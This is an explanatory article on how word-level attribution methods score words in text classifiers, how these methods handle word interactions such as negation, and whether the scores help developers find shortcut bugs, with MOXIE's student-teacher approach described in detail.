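# Explaining text classifiers by the influence of words in context, and testing whether the explanations help find bugs

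## What a word-level explanation is and what debugging needs from it

A text classifier sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, toxic or acceptable comments, and favourable or unfavourable reviews. Developers build one by training a model on texts that people have labelled. The result is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a text got a particular label. A word-level explanation is an attempt to account for one decision by scoring how much each word in the text contributed to it. The main practical use of such explanations is debugging. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites research on deployed systems in which engineers and scientists used explanations mostly to find faults in their models.

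### From text to label

Much of the research on these explanations uses movie reviews. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 single sentences from movie reviews, according to its page on the dataset host Hugging Face. SST-2 is the version with two labels, positive and negative, and is one of the nine tasks in *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark for English language understanding. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes the two labels as balanced and gives an average sentence length of 20 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

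*Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words* (Kumar, Dixit and Shah, 2021) describes a classifier for this task in two steps. A representation module M turns the text x into a vector z = M(x), a list of numbers that represents the whole text. A linear layer C then turns z into one score per label, y = C(z), and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. The scores are more useful than the label for explaining a decision, because a score can change when the label doesn't. For example, deleting a word may leave the label at "positive" while its score falls from near-certainty to just above the next highest score. Most explanation methods try to trace such changes back to words.

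Today M is usually an encoder such as BERT, a language model trained on a large body of general text, which a developer then fine-tunes (trains further) on labelled examples. The alternative is to give a large language model the text and ask it for a label. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two on SST-2. Fine-tuned BERT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few worked examples in its prompt both reached 94.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o without examples reached 87.0%. On the longer reviews of the IMDB dataset, the large language models did slightly better. These models are no longer the newest of their kind, so the accuracy figures will become outdated, but BERT cost far less, at about $8 per million SST-2 sentences against about $600 for Claude with examples. Labelled data also still help. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports that systems that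 compare a text's vector with those of labelled examples have a 5.6-point advantage over unaided language models.

A developer can read the label scores directly from a fine-tuned encoder, but commercial language-model interfaces, as Valdes Gonzalez points out, typically return only the answer or some provider-specific substitute for its probability. Methods that measure how a score changes when a word is removed therefore suit encoders best.

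### Right for the wrong reasons

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, labelled texts kept out of training. This reveals when a classifier has merely memorised its training texts, but it does not reveal a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data but not for the intended task. The test texts come from the same collection as the training texts, so the shortcut works on them too. Idahl and colleagues call the resulting faults "right for the wrong reasons" bugs. A classifier with such a bug has high test accuracy but starts making mistakes on texts from other sources.

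Even a test set that contains counterexamples may give little warning if the shortcut is rare. Suppose a classifier is right on 93% of texts in general but on only half of the 3% that contain some misleading word. Its overall accuracy drops by about 1.3 points, and the cause can't be identified from that number.

Reviewers on IMDB often end with a rating, such as "3 out of 10". In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a classifier on IMDB reviews that was right on 95.9% of test reviews, then built a second program to search for small edits that would flip the classifier's prediction. One review praised the film's characters, its storytelling and its "outstanding acting abilities", and ended with 7/10. Changing the 7 to a 4 turned the prediction negative, even though all the praise remained. Across the 902 reviews for which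 a very small edit was enough, the tokens that the program removed most disproportionately to turn a positive prediction negative were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10".

Ross and colleagues conclude that their classifier "may ignore" the content of a review when a score is present. Bastings and colleagues state the finding more strongly, saying that classifiers learn to "largely ignore" the text once a rating appears. The experiment better supports the cautious wording. The program searched for small changes that flip a prediction, and the count covered only the smallest, so the experiment shows that a rating can override a page of praise, but not how often this happens. This is still a bug, because a sentiment classifier is supposed to judge what the review says rather than just detect a score.

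Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, measured how much ordinary test accuracy can overstate a classifier's ability to recognize sentiment. They paid people to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews while changing as little else as possible, in some cases just by replacing "3 stars" with "8 stars". Genre, plot and cast stayed the same, so a model that relied on them to predict sentiment would now make mistakes. A bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of neural network, was trained on original reviews and scored 79.3% on other originals but 55.7% on rewritten ones, not far above guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less. When the LSTM was trained on rewritten reviews instead, it scored only 62.5% on originals. The rewritten texts evidently had regularities of their own, which may account for part of each drop.

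Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give good evidence in *UNMASK* that studying the data alone, by listing the words that occur suspiciously often with one label, is not enough to find a model's shortcuts. They worked mainly with MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They found ten surface patterns that reliably occurred with a label, then rewrote texts to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the model's probability for that label fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a close relative with more pre-training, depended on six. One pattern that neither model used had a very strong statistical tie to its label, with an odds ratio of about 10.

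On SST-2 and IMDB, the same procedure found no exploited shortcuts among the thirteen patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because words of praise are legitimate evidence for a positive label. The result comes from a single training run of BERT, which is too little evidence to rule out shortcuts in film-review classifiers generally. It does show why a table of word frequencies cannot establish whether a model exploits a shortcut. Two models can learn different rules from the same data, so a developer needs evidence about the particular model at hand.

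### Two highlightings of one sentence

An attribution score is a number representing how much a word contributed to a classifier's decision on one text. Kumar and colleagues report scores for the SST-2 sentence "it's a charming and often affecting journey", which the classifier labelled positive. The two highest were 0.38 for "charming" and 0.12 for "affecting", on a scale from −1 (pushes strongly towards negative) to 1 (pushes strongly towards positive). Software often displays such scores as coloured highlights over the text.

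Now take another sentence from the same dataset, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A classifier labels it positive, correctly. Here are two highlightings that an explanation method might produce, with the high-scoring words in bold:

> a **gorgeous**, **witty**, **seductive** movie

> a gorgeous, witty, seductive **movie**

Most people would prefer the explanation that highlights the adjectives, because it matches how a person would justify the label. A developer who saw it would probably feel reassured and move on. Highlighting "movie" looks like a malfunction, since the word is neutral and appears in both good and bad reviews.

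But suppose the classifier has learned to treat "movie" as a sign of positive sentiment. Idahl and colleagues produced this bug by deleting every negative sentence containing "movie" from the dataset before training. The resulting model's accuracy on test sentences with the word fell to 47.5%. For a developer debugging that model, the odd-looking explanation that highlights "movie" is more useful than the one that highlights the adjectives. It suggests trying a sentence such as "a dull, clumsy movie" and then checking the training data, whereas the highlighted adjectives lead the developer to approve a broken classifier. If the classifier is sound, however, highlighting "movie" leads the developer to look for a bug that does not exist.

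This example is slightly oversimplified, because the contrast between the two pictures assumes that the shortcut word, "movie", has most of the influence on the prediction. The sentence also contains three words of praise, and a classifier may well have learned both the vocabulary of praise and the false rule. It would then have more evidence than it needs to answer "positive", and an accurate highlighting might mark all four words.

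Developers do face conflicts like this one. Bastings and colleagues ran four common scoring methods on a single BERT prediction for an SST-2 sentence that mentions Eastwood. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and one placed it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of treating famous names as a sign of quality could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method they used.

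### Plausible, faithful, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong prediction as easily as a right one. In the example, highlighting the adjectives is plausible whichever classifier produced the label, because plausibility depends only on the reader and the sentence. Faithfulness depends on the classifier, so the same highlighting accurately describes a sound model but not the one with the "movie" bug.

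So nobody can establish that an explanation is faithful just by looking at its highlights and approving of them. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need any. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the two top-scoring words in a sentence about a "commercial yet inventive filmmaker" were "allows", at 0.97, and "inventive", at 0.91. "Inventive" looks right, but "allows" looks like a mistake. The mistake could be in the scoring method or in the classifier, and the developer is trying to find mistakes in the classifier. Rejecting explanations because they look silly would therefore discard evidence of bugs. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about the opposite error, trusting an explanation because it is persuasive. They imagine a judge who relies on a convincing but false account of why a model expects a defendant to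 reoffend.

They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it fails. A developer can reasonably ask only whether a method is faithful enough for the task at hand, on this model and this kind of text.

The debugging utility of an explanation is how much it improves someone's success at finding or fixing a fault. Faithfulness helps but does not guarantee this utility. Idahl and colleagues make the point with the sentence about the charming and affecting journey. It does not contain the word "movie", so a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier with the "movie" bug will highlight ordinary words of praise, and the developer will learn nothing about the bug. Fewer than 3.3% of the texts in Idahl and colleagues' dataset contain the planted word, so someone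 who reads explanations for twenty randomly chosen texts has at best an even chance of seeing it at all. Other shortcuts would stay hidden even in explanations of texts that trigger them. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could work out from a dozen sets of highlighted words that a classifier was responding to a certain grammatical construction at a certain position in the sentence.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see these highlights would get better at deciding which predictions to trust, because highlighted punctuation reliably indicates an error. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. The system would score well in a study that measured only people's success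 at accepting or rejecting predictions, but it would not help a developer find the cause of an error. Anyone who claims that explanations are useful therefore has to specify the task.

Researchers first need the word scores, either from a calculation on each text or from a second model that learns to predict them, as in Kumar and colleagues' system MOXIE. They then have to check the scores against the classifier, since a survey of readers can't show whether the scores match its behavior. Nobody has a complete list of naturally occurring bugs, so to measure detection, researchers plant a bug, confirm that the classifier has picked it up, and count how often each method ranks the planted word at the top. After that, it makes sense to ask people to look for the bug with and without explanations. Repair comes last and is a separate problem, since a developer may know that a classifier treats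 "movie" as praise and still have no good way to correct it.

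## Computing word scores one text at a time, and why context makes it hard

Software calculates most attribution scores one text at a time. It runs the classifier on altered copies of the text, or measures how sensitive the output is to each word, and turns the results into one number per word. The standard calculations tend to agree when words act separately but disagree when one word changes the effect of another, and two words are enough to show this.

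A toy classifier outputs a sentiment score, positive for praise and negative for criticism. It gives the empty text 0, "good" +2, "not" −0.5 and "not good" −2. These four numbers describe the model completely, so if two methods give the words in "not good" different scores, the difference can't be due to missing information about the model.

### Taking words out

The simplest method is leaving one out, also known as occlusion. It compares the output f for the full text with the output after deleting a word or putting a placeholder in its position:

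score(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

For "not" this gives −2 − 2 = −4, and for "good" it gives −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5. Scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier.

The negative score for "good" is correct, because "good" makes the text more negative when "not" comes before it. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in "not interesting", where occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score. The −1.5 doesn't mean that the model treats "good" as a criticism, and a developer who read it that way would look for a bug that doesn't exist.

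Shapley values take a different approach. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game, and here the players are words. Start from the empty text, add the words one at a time, note how much the output changes when a given word arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. If "good" arrives first, it adds 2. If it arrives after "not", the output goes from −0.5 to −2, a change of −1.5. The average is +0.25. By the same steps, "not" gets (−0.5 − 4)/2 = −2.25. In general, with S standing for any set of the other words,

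score(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the full text and the empty one, here −2. The price is a run of the classifier for every subset of words, which for a 20-word sentence means more than a million runs, so software samples instead. Even with sampling it is slow. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, timed SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, at 11.56 seconds per text with 5,000 samples.

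LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the altered copies. It masks random subsets of the words, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits

f(copy) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are the scores. The user has to choose the number of copies, the way of removing a word, and how quickly a copy loses influence as it grows less like the original. Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000 copies, and removed words by deleting them or by substituting either the mask token or the token for unknown words.

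These settings can change the sign of a score. The toy text has only four possible copies. If all four have equal weight, LIME gives "not" a score of −2.25 and "good" a score of +0.25, which match their Shapley values. If the empty copy has zero weight, the other three determine the fit exactly, and the scores become −4 and −1.5, which match the leave-one-out scores.

### Following the gradient

A neural classifier represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers. The gradient ∇ᵢf is a list of the same length, showing how fast the output changes with each number in token i's embedding. Computing the gradients for all tokens requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which took about 0.01 seconds per text in Leemann and colleagues' timings.

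The gradient norm reduces each token's list of gradient values to one number, either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). Some researchers have used the plain mean, in which positive and negative values cancel. A norm is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word raises or lowers the output. Gradient times input can be positive or negative because it is the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, score(i) = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ.

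Both depend on the slope at a single point. If a confident classifier's output has levelled off, a small change to even a decisive word makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show that in transformers such as BERT, the gradient reflects the function only locally and does not reliably identify what each input contributed.

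Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging slopes along a path. The user picks a baseline b to represent the absence of information, such as a list of zeros or the embedding of the mask token. The software then moves from the baseline to the real text in m equal steps:

score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵢf( b + (k/m)(x − b) ), summed over k = 1 to m

Bastings and colleagues compared 100 steps with 1,000 and found little difference, but the choice of baseline mattered a good deal for BERT.

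The toy model has no slopes until it is extended to partial amounts of each word. Let g and h be the amounts of "good" and "not" present, each between 0 and 1, and let the output be 2g − 0.5h − 3.5gh. This formula reproduces all four original outputs. At the full text, where g = h = 1, the slope for "good" is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 and the slope for "not" is −0.5 − 3.5 = −4. Along the straight path from g = h = 0 to the full text, the slopes average +0.25 for "good" and −2.25 for "not".

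| Method | "not" | "good" | Cost for a text of n words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one out | −4 | −1.5 | n + 1 runs |
| Gradient norm | 4 | 1.5 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | −4 | −1.5 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −2.25 | +0.25 | commonly 100 to 1,000 passes each way |
| LIME, all copies equal | −2.25 | +0.25 | commonly 100 to 3,000 runs |
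| Shapley | −2.25 | +0.25 | 2ⁿ runs if exact |
| The word by itself | −0.5 | +2 | n runs |

The sign of the score for "good" depends on the method because each method measures something different. Leaving one out measures how the classifier's score for this text would change if "good" were removed and "not" stayed. Shapley measures the word's share of the difference in score between the empty text and the full one. Scoring the word by itself ignores the rest of the sentence. All three results are correct for what they measure, but a developer who sees only one can easily mistake it for one of the others.

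What the single-word scores can't show separately is the interaction between the two words:

f("not good") − f("not") − f("good") + f(empty) = −2 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3.5

The pair scores 3.5 lower than the sum of the two words' separate effects. Leaving one out assigns the full −3.5 to each word, which changes +2 to −1.5 and −0.5 to −4. Shapley assigns half to each. The developer can't tell from either split that the model has learned negation, which is the important finding here.

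### Scoring whole phrases

One way to recover the interaction is to score "not good" as a phrase and compare it with its parts. Contextual decomposition, which W. James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu introduced in 2018 for LSTMs, does this inside the network. It splits each intermediate vector h into β, the part that comes from the phrase alone, and γ, the part that involves other words. A linear layer poses no difficulty, because the software can multiply β and γ by the layer's weights separately. Where the network multiplies two vectors together, any product that contains a γ stays out of β. At a non-linear activation σ no exact split exists, so the method averages the effect of the phrase with and without the rest of the text. Leaving out constant terms, the new phrase part is

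β′ = ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½[σ(β) − σ(0)]

At the last layer, the output weights convert β into the phrase's score.

Jin and colleagues object that γ appears in this formula, so the score still depends on the surrounding words. Suppose σ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and β is 2. If the rest of the text contributes γ = 3, then β′ is 2, but if it contributes γ = −3, then β′ is only 1 for the same phrase. This matters because the interaction is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts, and that difference is wrong if the parts' scores already contain some of the interaction.

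Their own method, Sampling and Occlusion, keeps the phrase and varies its surroundings. A language model trained on the same texts proposes new words for the positions around the phrase. For each of K proposals, the classifier runs once with the phrase in place and once with padding instead, and the score is the average difference:

score(p) = (1/K) Σ [ f(phrase in context k) − f(padding in context k) ]

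Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and replaced 10 neighbouring words, so each phrase needs 40 runs of the classifier plus the sampling. Suppose that for "good" in the toy example, 18 of the 20 sampled neighbours are neutral and two are "not". The score is then (18 × 2 − 2 × 1.5)/20 = 1.65, which is clearly positive. The phrase "not good" has a clearly negative score, and a tree diagram with words at the bottom and longer phrases above them shows where the sign changes.

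Jin and colleagues evaluated the word scores by comparing them with the weights of a linear model that ignores word order. For phrases, they used people's sentiment ratings from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On BERT, Sampling and Occlusion had a correlation of 0.66 with the phrase ratings, against 0.41 for ordinary occlusion and 0.31 for contextual decomposition. On an LSTM, its correlation was 0.565, barely higher than the 0.559 from feeding the phrase to the model by itself. They also asked people to rank the diagrams by how much each made them want to trust the model, and on BERT, Sampling and Occlusion ranked above two other methods.

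These results are mostly evidence of plausibility: a method that correctly exposed the "movie" bug would lose marks for disagreeing with the raters.

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, a method that builds the tree from the top down. HEDGE considers every place where the text could be cut in two, computes the interaction between the pieces on either side, and cuts where the interaction is weakest. It repeats this until only single words remain, so words that depend on each other stay together longest. The interaction is the same four-term difference as in the toy example, averaged over different combinations of neighbouring pieces. HEDGE includes only a couple of neighbours to limit how many times the classifier has to run. To score a piece, it masks the rest of the text and takes the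 classifier's output for the predicted label minus the highest output for any other label.

One of their examples shows how this could help with debugging. An LSTM classified a positive review containing "not a bad" as negative, while BERT classified it correctly. In BERT's tree, "not a bad" appeared as a unit at the first cut. In the LSTM's tree, "bad" pushed the prediction towards negative without any sign that "not" had modified it. Word scores alone would have shown "bad" as influential and left the cause of the error unclear.

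Chen and colleagues tested whether the models treated the top phrase as a unit by moving its words to random positions in the sentence. On SST-2, BERT's probability for its original label dropped by 0.124 on average and the LSTM's by only 0.020, which is consistent with BERT making more use of word combinations. They also showed nine crowd workers the highest-scoring phrase from each of 100 IMDB reviews and asked them to guess the model's label. For the LSTM, the guesses matched 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 82% with leaving one out. For BERT, the most accurate of the classifiers, they matched only 75% of the time with HEDGE. Like the phrase ratings, this test favors explanations that seem plausible to people.

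### Larger models and longer texts

Work since 2024 has either reduced the compute needed to score words for large language models or measured interactions between words in texts far too long for the older methods.

Much of the work on methods that need less computation builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each layer, working back to the input words. The shares in every layer must add up to the score of the prediction (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for the attention layers, where a transformer mixes information between words. Their method takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, and they applied it to language models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b.

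The rules are still in dispute. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions ignore the part of the network that encodes word position, so the shares no longer add up. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that AttnLRP can assign different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This is probably a more serious problem for debugging, because a developer wants to know how the network behaves, and the scores then depend partly on how it was written down.

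In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) present a newer method of this kind, which traces the score of the answer token back to the input words in one forward and one backward pass. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by removing, or keeping only, the tokens with the highest scores. On IMDB reviews it scored 30.2 on their combined measure, compared with 11.1 for integrated gradients, 1.7 for gradient times input and 1.5 for random scores. The method is fast because it treats the network as locally linear, but Jantsch and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer where inputs interact strongly. The words in "not good" interact in this way on a small scale. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through a commercial interface.

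Leemann and colleagues question whether one score per word can describe a transformer. They point out that attention weights always sum to 1, so an attention layer outputs a weighted average. Given "perfect perfect perfect", it averages three identical vectors and gets the same result as for a single "perfect", whereas a model that adds up word scores would triple its output. Their proof leaves out word positions, which real transformers encode, so they also trained real transformers on artificial texts in which each word had a fixed weight. As "perfect" was repeated, the correct output kept rising, but the models' outputs barely changed.

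Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word two numbers, a value v and an importance s:

f(text) = Σ αᵢ v(i), where αᵢ = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)), summed over all words j in the text

The value is the word's effect when it stands alone, and the importance determines how much weight it gets when other words are present. In one review "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. To test the scores, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens and used each method to predict the change in output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's. The version they tuned for this purpose took 3.77 seconds per text, about the same as LIME.

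Yet SLALOM cannot represent the toy classifier, because its output for two words is a weighted average of their values, and no weighted average of +2 and −0.5 equals −2. It can handle words that dilute each other's influence, but negation needs an explicit term for the pair. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not cover the meaning of phrases.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for such terms directly. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words mark "never" and "fails" as positive, which doesn't show that only the combination is positive. SPEX masks many subsets of the words and writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination. In the toy model, the term for "not" and "good" together has size 0.875, a quarter of the interaction. The equally weighted LIME fit misses each of the four outputs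 by the same amount.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ such terms, but in practice only a few are large. SPEX takes advantage of this by choosing the masks according to an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications. The few large terms then leave recognisable patterns in the outputs, which the software decodes to find the words involved. This works for texts of about 1,000 words, while earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX reconstructs model outputs on masked texts up to 20% better than single-word methods.

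They also used SPEX to examine a wrong answer. GPT-4o mini was given a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and was asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. It chose "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley scores attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that a four-way interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever" contributed to the error, which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. This is more specific, and a developer could test it by describing the same situation without those words, though it is only one example.

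The evidence that the interactions match human reasoning is weaker than it first appears. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary than rival interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators didn't mark which sentences work together, while SPEX outputs combinations. Agreement with the annotations can therefore confirm that SPEX found the right sentences, but it is little evidence that the interactions are right.

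The other obstacle is computation, since SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one text with 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this about tenfold by using the fact that when a large group of words matters together, smaller groups within it usually matter too. It fits boosted decision trees, which pick up such nested patterns well, to the model's outputs on randomly masked copies of the text, then reads the interactions off the trees. On IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words, a purely additive model stopped improving as more copies were added, while ProxySPEX kept getting better. This is good evidence that the additive model was missing interactions, because if sampling noise were the only problem, more copies would have fixed it. However, a close reconstruction takes about 200 terms, far more than anyone can take in from coloured highlights.

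### What a score commits to

Almost all of these methods explain one text at a time. A developer with 10,000 reviews has to repeat the calculation 10,000 times, and the result for "good" in one review does not carry over to the next. Sampling and Occlusion averages over invented contexts, and SLALOM can fit one set of scores for a whole vocabulary, but both give a word the same score wherever it appears. To learn in which contexts "good" turns negative, a developer first has to find such texts.

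The standard scores also make no testable predictions. A leave-one-out score records a difference that the software has already measured. A Shapley score is a share of a total, and no behaviour of the classifier could contradict it as long as the arithmetic is right. To test such scores, Leemann and colleagues had to interpret each one as the amount by which removing the word should lower the output. This interpretation fails on the toy model. Shapley's +0.25 for "good" would mean that deleting the word takes the output from −2 to −2.25, but the output actually rises to −0.5. The leave-one-out scores are right for single deletions by construction, but together they imply that deleting both words brings the output to +3.5, when the true value is 0.

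SLALOM and SPEX do better here because each fits a model that predicts the classifier's output for masked copies not used to fit it, and those predictions can be checked and found wrong. For SPEX, though, the copies all come from the text being explained, so even a perfect fit does not show how the same words would affect the output for another review.

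## Training a second model to predict a word's influence in context

To test whether a sentiment classifier treats "movie" as praise, a developer can put "movie" and some other noun into thousands of sentences and count how often the label changes. This is more direct than looking at the word scores for one review, which can't answer the question, but it takes thousands of runs of the classifier for every word. Kumar and colleagues' system, MOXIE (modeling context-sensitive influence of words), trains a second model to predict the results of such tests with less computation. The classifier is called the teacher model, and the second model, which imitates it, is called the student model. Most of the student's predictions are about what the teacher would do with a particular text, so a developer can check them by running the teacher on that text.

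### What the student learns

The teacher turns a text into a vector z, and its last layer C turns z into a score for each label. Replacing word i with a mask token gives a different vector, z′. The difference z − z′ represents what word i adds to the rest of the text. The student receives the masked text and the missing word as separate inputs and learns to predict this difference.

A context processor, which is a copy of the language model RoBERTa-base, reads the masked text and outputs a vector c at the position of the mask. A token processor, a second copy of RoBERTa-base, reads only the missing word and outputs a vector t. A small combining module then joins c + t, c − t and the element-by-element product of c and t into one long vector v, and passes it through two layers:

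r = W₂ tanh(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

The output r is the student's estimate of z − z′. Training adjusts all three parts to minimise the squared distance between z and z′ + r. To get a label, the student adds r to z′ and feeds the sum to the teacher's last layer, which computes C(z′ + r).

The toy classifier from earlier, which gives "good" +2, "not" −0.5 and "not good" −2, shows what the student has to learn. Suppose each vector is a single number, the sentiment score. For "good" in "not good", z is −2 and z′ is −0.5, so r should be −1.5. For "good" on its own, z is 2 and z′ is 0, so r should be +2. The token processor outputs the same t both times because its input is the same word, so the difference has to come from the context vector c and how the module combines it with t.

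Those two targets, −1.5 and +2, are also the leave-one-out scores. Since C is linear, masking a word changes the label scores by an amount that depends only on z − z′. So the student learns to predict leave-one-out results, as a vector it can add to any masked text.

Training each student on SST-2, whose training set has 67,349 texts, took Kumar and colleagues about six hours. They masked both single words and phrases found by a parser, so the student can score either. For a review saying that a film "sank from quirky to jerky to utter turkey", the two strongest word scores were 0.26 for "quirky" and −0.22 for "formula", which is part of the film's title. The strongest phrase score was −0.35 for "to utter turkey", which explains much better why the teacher labelled the review negative.

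### Trying thousands of words in one place

The context processor works without the missing word and the token processor without the context, so a developer can store their outputs. The developer runs the token processor once over a whole vocabulary and keeps the vectors. For a new context, the teacher and the context processor each run once on the masked text, and then only the combining module has to run for each candidate word.

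For a 20-token sentence, running RoBERTa-base takes roughly 240 times as much computation as applying W₁ and W₂ once. RoBERTa-base has twelve layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. At that size, W₁ and W₂ together have about 7.1 million weights, as many as one RoBERTa layer, and RoBERTa applies twelve such layers at each of the 20 positions. A deeper module that read the word and the context together might predict better, but it would have to run in full for every pair.

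Kumar and colleagues derive four kinds of output from r. The first is the influence score. To compute it, they apply C to r alone, convert the result to probabilities, and rescale the probability p of the positive label to run from −1 to 1. Their printed formula, 2p + 1, must be a mistake, because it gives values from 1 to 3. The correct formula is 2p − 1, so the score of 0.38 for "charming" corresponds to p = 0.69.

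With two labels, 2p − 1 equals tanh(d/2), where d is the positive label's score minus the negative label's. Large values of d all give results close to 1, so a d of 4 gives 0.96 and a d of 6 gives 0.995. In "holden caulfield did it better.", which the teacher wrongly labelled positive, "better" had an influence score of 0.97, and "did" and the full stop each had 0.93. It's hard to believe that the full stop mattered nearly as much as "better", but a developer can't tell from the scores whether it did.

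The second output, the unlike ratio, is the share of possible replacement words that would change the label:

u = (number of words w in V for which C(z′ + r_w) gives a different label) / (number of words in V)

Here r_w is the student's estimate for word w in this context, and V contains words with the same part of speech as the original (7,534 nouns, 3,394 adjectives, 79 prepositions and so on). A ratio of 0 means the rest of the text already determines the label, while a ratio near 1 means the label depends on this particular word. In the misclassified sentence "the iditarod lasts for days - this just felt like it did", "for" had the highest ratio, 78.48%, or 62 of the 79 prepositions. LIME, which fits a simple model to masked copies of the text, gave its highest scores to "did" and "lasts".

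The printed formula for the unlike ratio also appears to contain an error, since it adds r_w to z where the student's definition adds it to z′. The vector z already includes the original word, so the sum represents a text with both words in one position. Suppose a developer replaces "good" in the toy example "not good" with a word whose influence there is +1. The correct sum is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which changes the label to positive, while the printed formula gives −2 + 1 = −1, which leaves it negative. The formulas for the other two outputs omit both z and z′ and apply C to r alone. It is therefore unclear from the formulas which calculation produced the published results.

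The third output is a list of counterfactuals. The student tries every word in V, keeps those it predicts will change the label, and ranks them by confidence. For "a sometimes tedious film", one suggestion was to replace "tedious" with "heart-breaking". For the fourth output, the bias query, the developer instead stores the vectors for thousands of contexts and tries one or two words in all of them.

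### How often the teacher agrees

To test whether the student reproduces the teacher's labels on new texts, Kumar and colleagues mask each word of a text in turn and have the student predict the label with the word restored. They count the text as correct only if every prediction matches the teacher's label. As a baseline, they use the teacher's labels for the masked texts, which is the same as setting r to zero. With RoBERTa-base as the teacher, the student raised agreement from 78.64% to 89.24%, roughly halving the number of texts with a mismatch. The gain was similar for XLM-R, larger for BERT (from 73.48% to 87.64%) and smaller for RoBERTa-large (from 82.37% to 89.74%).

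They conclude that the student has learned how words and contexts interact. But part of the gain may come from RoBERTa's pre-training, which teaches it to predict masked words. The context processor can therefore often infer that "very, very" comes before a word like "slow", and predict that word's influence without the token processor. A student with the token processor switched off would have been a better comparison.

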